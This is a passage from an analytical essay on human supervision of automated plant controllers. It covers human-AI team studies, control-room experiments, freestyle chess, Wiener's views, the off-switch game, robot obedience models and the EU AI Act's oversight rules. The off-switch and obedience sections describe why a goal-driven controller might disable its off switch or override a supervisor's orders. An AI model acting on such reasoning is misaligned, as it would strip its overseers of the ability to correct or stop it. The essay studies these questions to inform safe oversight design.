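#### A repeat with newer AI

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies, nearly all of which were new to the analysis. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments allowed a comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone, and in these the combinations again did worse (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to g = −0.20.

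The agreement suggests that the earlier result was not specific to older AI, but it doesn't independently confirm that result because the same team did both analyses with similar methods. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI checked decisions about whether to include papers after a full reading, and agreed with 83 percent of those it checked.

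The two analyses differ on whether explanations from the AI help. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis people improved more when they had explanations. The 2026 analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, which only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had planned in advance. The 2026 findings are exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

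Dividing the work is nevertheless promising for a plant. An operator could inspect the equipment and report what the instruments miss, such as the dismantled pump, instead of reviewing every setpoint. The controller could then account for these reports in its calculations, and the operator would have fewer chances to overrule it on a vague suspicion.

### Control-room experiments with AI advice

Few of these experiments resemble a control room. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Managing the unexpected*, which tested AI advice on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed the results of 87.

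The researchers divided them into four groups. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and the third had the filter and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both, together with an AI adviser that detected faults early, warned of the consequences and listed the steps to take. Comparing the last two groups, with 21 people in each, shows what the advice added:

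| Fault | Difficulty | Significant effects of AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails in the methanol tank | Low | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Medium | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate adjustments, less serious consequences |
| Cooling fault threatens to overheat the reactor, with a flood of alarms | High | More alarms acknowledged |

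In the hardest case, the participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field operator could repair the cooling system. The advice made little measurable difference there. It also didn't significantly change the error rate for any of the three faults. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The much simpler alarm filter reduced the error rate in the hardest case, compared with ordinary alarms. But this was one of about 30 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance, so the result needs to be replicated.

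*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants who faced the same faults with or without the advice. Those who had it acted faster and more accurately, but the plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups. The advised participants also scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the advice. If so, the advice could improve operators' results while leaving operators less able to notice when it is wrong.

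Abbas and colleagues also compared the participants' settings with those the AI recommended. Participants whose settings differed more from the recommendations tended to recover the plant more slowly and less successfully. This suggests that following the advice was usually better, but less capable participants may have strayed further from it and been slower for other reasons.

The three papers share researchers and a simulator, so they are not three independent confirmations. Abbas and colleagues describe a separate experiment on nuclear plant procedures with 32 graduate students, in which a support system reduced both errors and decision time by 25 percent.

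The formaldehyde experiments show that AI advice can help a person run a plant, but not whether a person improves on the AI, because the AI never handled the faults alone. A fair test of Sheridan's claim would use experienced operators and add a group in which the AI works alone. Some faults would also have to involve a fact that only the operators could know, because such knowledge is their most likely advantage.

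### Human-computer chess

In freestyle chess, players may use computers without restriction during a game. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* counts eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and notes that a team of people and computers is commonly called a centaur. About 50 teams entered the qualifying stage of the first tournament. One view at the time, reported in ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, was that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

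The surprise winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters on the way (ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005)). Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, far below the 2200 needed to be a master. Two entries using Hydra, a powerful machine built for chess, had already been eliminated (ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005)).

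Kasparov later credited the amateurs' win to their method of working with the computers. They can hardly have been better than the grandmasters at finding moves, but they may, for example, have been better at deciding which positions needed more analysis and which program to believe. One tournament is weak evidence, but it suggests that skill at using a machine's advice can differ from skill at the task itself.

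Two years later, in the sixth tournament, the program Rybka came first in the qualifying stage, running on 32 processors without human help (Nickel, in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But it finished sixth in the final, behind the winning team of Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author, and his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). So people could still add something in 2007, although Rajlich's knowledge of his own program makes him an unusual example.

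These results don't show what a person adds today, because chess programs have become much stronger since. Good direct comparisons of a leading program with and without human help are hard to find. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and many competitions allow computers, most games now end in draws, which leaves a person little room to show an advantage. The override arithmetic also suggests that a person adds little, because when a program makes very few mistakes, its human partner has few to correct and many good moves to spoil.

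Human supervisors might remain useful for longer in a plant than in chess. A chess program has the entire position in its memory, so a human partner can't supply any missing facts about the board. A plant controller, however well it reasons, may have no record that a pump has been dismantled. A plant also changes as its catalyst ages and engineers replace equipment, whereas the rules of chess stay the same.

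The effects of an action are also less certain in a plant than in chess, where a legal move changes the board exactly as expected. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that a plant's equipment may be able to carry out a command that is still wrong for the current state of the process, so a test has to examine how the process behaves afterwards. But this uncertainty also affects the operator, who may have only a few minutes and cannot take back a mistake, whereas a chess player can try a computer's suggestion on a spare board first.

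The comparison with chess is therefore most misleading when the supervisor knows something the controller doesn't, and more useful when the supervisor's advantage is judgement. Even the advantage in information disappears once the maintenance system marks the pump as unavailable and the controller can read that entry.

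## Who sets the goal and has the last word

A controller can be better than its supervisor at reaching a goal without having the authority to choose that goal. Ashby's homeostat searched for a stable arrangement, but Ashby decided that it should be stable. In a plant, the owners decide what to make, engineers and regulators set the safe limits, and supervisors choose setpoints within those limits. Supervisors usually also have the last word, because they can override or stop the controller.

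### The bottle factory

The program in Wiener's bottle factory maximizes output until the owner is bankrupt, although the owner presumably wanted to make money. Suppose a bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 15, and customers buy 1 million a month. Making 1 million bottles a month earns the owner $50,000. Making 3 million costs $300,000 and brings in $150,000, so after six months the owner has lost $900,000 and has 12 million unsold bottles. A more capable controller that raised output to 4 million a month would increase the loss to $1.5 million over the same period.

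Telling the controller to maximize profit would help only if it also received the sales figures. The usual formula for real-time optimization counts everything the plant produces at full price, whether or not anyone buys it, so somebody has to notice that the market is full and limit production.

Wiener also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. His son is then killed by factory machinery, and the son's employer gives the father exactly that sum. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener observes that magic grants what people ask for, not what they should have asked for or what they intended. He expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine that had learned to win a war game would pursue victory as the rules defined it, even if that destroyed its own side, unless the programmers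 had included survival in the definition.

People usually catch such mistakes by comparing early results with what they wanted. Wiener thought catastrophe became much more likely if nobody could inspect the machine until it had reached its final goal. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle for taking over. He thought fail-safe devices help against dangers people already understand but do little against unrecognized ones. A high-pressure trip would not have saved the bottle factory, because its equipment was working perfectly.

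### Intelligence and subservience

Wiener doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He compared the problem to slavery, which he condemned as cruel and also considered self-contradictory, because slaveholders want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them but also subservient. He thought that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters instead of obeying them.

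The comparison is imperfect, because the philosopher had purposes of his own, while Samuel argued that a machine's purposes all come from its programmers. But a controller with no will of its own could still come to dominate its supervisor. If the supervisor relies on it for the forecast, the list of options and the estimated cost of each, they are unlikely to choose an option it leaves out.

An intelligent controller can also predict that an order will defeat its own purpose. Suppose a supervisor orders more feed to catch up on production, and the controller calculates that this will trip the reactor within an hour and lose more production than it gains. The controller cannot both follow the order and serve the supervisor's purpose. A simpler controller would increase the feed because it could not predict the trip.

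### What must stay with people

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener advised people working with computers to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave the computer's share to the computer. He thought any sensible person would put human purposes first. He also thought the brain's chief advantage over the computer was its ability to work with vague ideas, as in poems and novels. Many goals start out vague. A plant's owners may want to be good neighbours long before anyone turns that into a limit on noise or smoke.

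In a February 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that an automaton may give people what they ask for, but "it won't tell you what to ask for". For nuclear war, he wanted machines that would work out the consequences under many different circumstances and, importantly, tell people when not to push the button, rather than when to push it. By the same approach, a plant's controller would forecast the results of several production plans, and people would choose among them.

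When the interviewer asked whether machines would become smarter than people, Wiener replied that if people were not smarter than the machine, it would be "just too bad", but that people would be committing suicide, not being assassinated by the machine. He saw the main danger as intellectual laziness, with people letting machines decide how machines should be used.

Wiener's division is now partly out of date. Language models can work with vague requests, and a plant manager who asks one what goals the plant should have will get a sensible list. But those suggestions take effect only when someone with authority adopts them, so the division works better as a rule about who should decide than as a description of what machines can do.

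Bainbridge had more practical reasons for expecting that automated systems would always involve people substantially. She wrote that efficiency is not the only criterion, that the product may not be valuable enough to justify automating every mode of operation, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

The argument from cost weakens as automation becomes cheaper. The argument from public consent does not, because people who live near a plant bear some of its risk and may object to an unstaffed control room even if it has a better safety record. The public probably will not always insist on a human supervisor, since passengers already accept driverless metro trains. A company may also keep a supervisor mainly to reassure the public. If that supervisor cannot understand the controller's actions in time to correct them, residents will have given their consent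 in the false belief that the supervisor protects them.

### The off-switch game

The supervisor has the last word only if the controller leaves the off switch alone. A machine with a fixed goal may have a reason to disable the switch even without a survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a machine would instead have a reason to let a person decide whether to switch it off.

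The game has a robot and a human, who correspond to a controller and its supervisor. The controller's aim is to do what is best for the supervisor, but it is not sure what that is. It has an action in mind and chooses among three moves:

- Act at once, without giving the supervisor a chance to object.
- Propose the action and wait, so that the supervisor can either allow it or switch the controller off.
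- Switch itself off.

The action has some value U to the supervisor, and switching off has a value of 0. A supervisor who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. A controller that waits gets the benefit of every good action and avoids the harm of every bad one. Waiting is never worse than the other moves, and it is better if the controller thinks the action could be good or bad.

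This result depends on the controller treating the supervisor's decision as evidence about its action. If a person who knows what they want presses the switch, the action was probably bad. A power cut caused by lightning provides no such evidence, so the controller would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

#### A supervisor who makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Acting at once has an average value of

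10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the controller waits, the supervisor allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. The average value is then

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

If p is at least one half, acting at once is at least as good as switching off, so the remaining choice is between acting and waiting. Waiting is better only if p − e is greater than 2p − 1, or equivalently, if e is less than 1 − p. The table gives the values for controllers that are 60 percent and 95 percent sure the action is good.

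| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Wait; supervisor never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait; supervisor errs 1 time in 10 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Wait; supervisor errs 3 times in 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Waiting is better if the supervisor errs less than | 40% of the time | 5% of the time |

The less certain controller should wait even for a rather poor supervisor. The more certain one should wait only for a supervisor who errs less than 1 time in 20, and even a perfect supervisor would add just 0.5. A controller therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. The override arithmetic gave a similar result, since a supervisor has little to correct when the controller makes few mistakes.

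Possible disasters strengthen the case for waiting. If the bad outcome is −1,000 instead of −10 and the controller is 99 percent sure, acting at once is worth −0.1 on average, while waiting for a supervisor who is wrong 1 time in 10 is worth about 7.9. Acting at once is better only when the controller is more than about 99.9 percent sure.

Waiting also has no penalty in the game, whereas in a plant the process keeps moving during the delay. At p = 0.6, waiting for the supervisor who errs 1 time in 10 is worth 3 units more than acting at once. If the delay does more than 3 units of harm, the controller should act at once.

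#### How the supervisor's errors are distributed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more detailed model, in which the supervisor errs less often when more is at stake. The probability of allowing an action is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how error-prone the supervisor is. With β = 5, the supervisor wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12 percent of the time, but one worth 1 about 45 percent of the time. This is reasonable if people take more care over important decisions. It does not fit Three Mile Island, where trained operators made a very costly mistake under pressure.

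If the controller's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average responsiveness of the supervisor) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. A correction is a supervisor's decision that goes against the controller's best guess. The second term is what the controller would lose if these corrections came at random. Waiting is therefore best when the controller is very uncertain and its supervisor is discerning. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child does not, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

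*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a later paper (2017), describes the bell curve and the formula for human error as typically unrealistic assumptions. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the controller's choice depends on only five statistics.

#### What designers can do

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a controller is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident controller is difficult to correct. If designers exaggerate the uncertainty to keep the controller deferential, it defers more but achieves less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

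The researchers also point out that in their game the controller can learn about U only from the supervisor's decision. If it had another source of information, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

Engineers in a plant can keep the trip system independent of the controller, so they don't have to rely on the controller's incentives to protect the switch. The game is more useful for deciding when a controller should ask for approval. Even if a controller had an exact model of what its supervisor wanted, asking might still be useful because, according to the paper, the supervisor may have a crucial fact that the machine lacks.

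### When disobedience serves people better

In the off-switch game, the controller proposes an action and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied the reverse arrangement, in which a person gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. They argue that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

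In their model, the person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to infer from the orders what the person wants. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, like Samuel's score for a checkers position, and the robot estimates the weights.

A robot's best policy is to obey every order if the person giving the orders never makes a mistake. If the person sometimes does, a robot that correctly weighs all the evidence does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and better whenever its policy leads it to depart from an order. For example, suppose a supervisor has kept a reactor between 115 and 125 °C in 200 orders, and then enters a setpoint of 210 °C. The supervisor probably meant 120. An obedient controller would start heating the reactor towards its trip at 175 °C, but one that had learned from the earlier orders would not.

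Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. As the robot learned, it did better than an obedient robot would have, and it obeyed less, until it followed an order only when that was the best action available. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted because their orders were less informative.

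#### A wrong model of what people want

The advantage can reverse if the robot's list of features leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a plant running at full rate has to burn off surplus gas in a flare, which keeps the neighbouring town awake at night. Production at full rate is worth 10 units, but the disturbance at night subtracts 8, leaving 2. Production at a reduced rate is worth 6 and needs no flare. The supervisor therefore orders full rate by day and the reduced rate at night.

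A controller that considers only production has learned from the daytime orders that more is better. It treats the night order as a mistake and stays at full rate, so the result is worth 2 instead of 6. If the factors it considers had included the flare, even with an unknown weight, it could have learned from a few night orders that the flare mattered.

In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few, although they cannot include a feature that nobody has thought of.

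Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each order on its own, whether its best estimate of the person's wishes would have led it to the same action. If the list is complete, the two actions nearly always match. If they often differ, the list is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot that ran this test on its first ten orders did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

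The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not human participants. The detailed analysis also treats decisions as independent, but in a plant an order at noon can determine what is possible at one o'clock. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

Their model leaves out the simple option of asking the supervisor. A controller that received an order for 210 °C could show the supervisor the usual range and request confirmation. This would take a few seconds and leave the decision with the supervisor, but it would not work in an emergency with no time for a reply.

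### A controller that is wrongly sure

The probability p in the off-switch game is the controller's own estimate, and it may be wrong. If a controller estimates that 95 percent of its actions are good when only 60 percent are, it will act at once and gain 2 on average. It would have gained 5 by waiting for a supervisor who errs 1 time in 10. If it makes the opposite mistake and estimates 60 percent when the true figure is 95, it will wait and gain 8.5, instead of the 9 it would have gained by acting at once. In this example overconfidence loses six times as much as underconfidence, which is a reason to defer when the estimate is doubtful.

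Engineers can test whether a controller's confidence is justified. Of the decisions it rates 95 percent likely to be right, about 95 in 100 should be right. A plant can collect enough routine decisions to check this, but not enough serious emergencies. A controller could be well calibrated on routine upsets but badly overconfident in an emergency its simulator did not include. In Alhazmi's trial, one of the language models replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one and acted on the wrong one until the plant tripped.

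A controller can be wrongly confident, so its stated confidence is not a sufficient reason to skip the supervisor's approval. But supervisors can be overconfident too, so this risk alone does not show that they should have the last word.

### Accountability

The off-switch game gives the supervisor authority only if their decisions improve the result. Authority can also rest on accountability. On this view, the people who must answer for a decision or live with its consequences are entitled to make it, even if a machine would choose better. For example, a town may refuse a nearby chemical plant without proving that its risk assessment is more accurate than the company's.

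In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener worried that people would try to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it elsewhere, for example on a mechanical device that nobody fully understands but that people presume to be objective. He compares this to giving blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad, so that no member can be sure of having fired a fatal shot.

Sharma and Pursiainen similarly warn that delegating decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. They would keep people in command during crises partly because some choices require political, legal and ethical accountability. In an electricity shortage, for instance, somebody has to decide whether a factory or a residential district loses power first. A controller can calculate the effects of each choice, but officials can be made to explain their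 decision and can be voted out of office.

However, a company can be accountable for an automated system's actions without a person approving each one. Knight Capital answered for its router's trades, and a company can likewise be responsible for its controller's choice of valve positions. Making an operator answer for decisions made too fast to understand would be unfair, and it would protect the managers who chose to run the plant that way. The argument from accountability is therefore strongest for decisions about goals, acceptable risks and whether to run the plant at all, which people usually have time to consider.

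### Machines that learn what people want

If people keep the last word because they know what people want, they may lose that advantage as machines learn this from them. Milli and colleagues' robot learns in a simple way, by inferring preferences from orders. Wiener described a similar possibility for translation. He saw no prospect of reducing good translation to a complete set of rules, so he proposed that an expert translator teach the machine by correcting its exercises. He thought the machine might eventually learn enough to do without the expert, except perhaps for an occasional refresher course.

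In the same way, a plant controller could learn how its supervisors balance production against steam, noise and wear on the equipment. It might even predict their choices more consistently than they make them, as the formulas fitted to clinicians' diagnoses did. So a machine could eventually learn what humans know from experience about what people want.

There are still reasons to keep asking people what they want. A supervisor's orders show what the supervisor wants, which may not be what the neighbours want. People also change their minds as circumstances change. Wiener argued that a society has to reconsider its old optimum from time to time, and a controller trained on ten years of orders could preserve priorities its owners have since abandoned.

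Being able to predict a choice also does not give someone the right to make it. A person who can always predict how a friend will vote is still not allowed to cast the friend's ballot. A controller that predicts its owners' wishes perfectly can save them time by making routine decisions, but only the owners can authorize it to make them, and they need to be able to withdraw that authority.

### What European law requires

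*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. In a chemical plant, a safe stop may require the cooling to keep running after the controller stops.

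The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these obligations. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI covered by Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the infrastructure rules cover AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. A controller that protects a power grid could therefore be covered, while one that only reduces steam use might not be. The list does not include chemical plants as a category, although the product-safety laws may cover some of their equipment.

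The Act does not ban fully automatic operation, but it requires suitable oversight measures, which may include built-in limits the system cannot override. Such limits are a more direct safeguard than designing a controller with an incentive to let people switch it off.

Under the EU AI Act, companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, these people have to understand when something might be wrong with the system and know when to question its decisions. For biometric identification, but not for infrastructure, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it.

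But the Act does not require supervisors to judge better than the controller or to catch a minimum share of its errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a control room has a stop button and its operators have training certificates. An experiment could give operators a mix of good and bad controller decisions on a simulator, under realistic time limits, and count how many of each they overrule.
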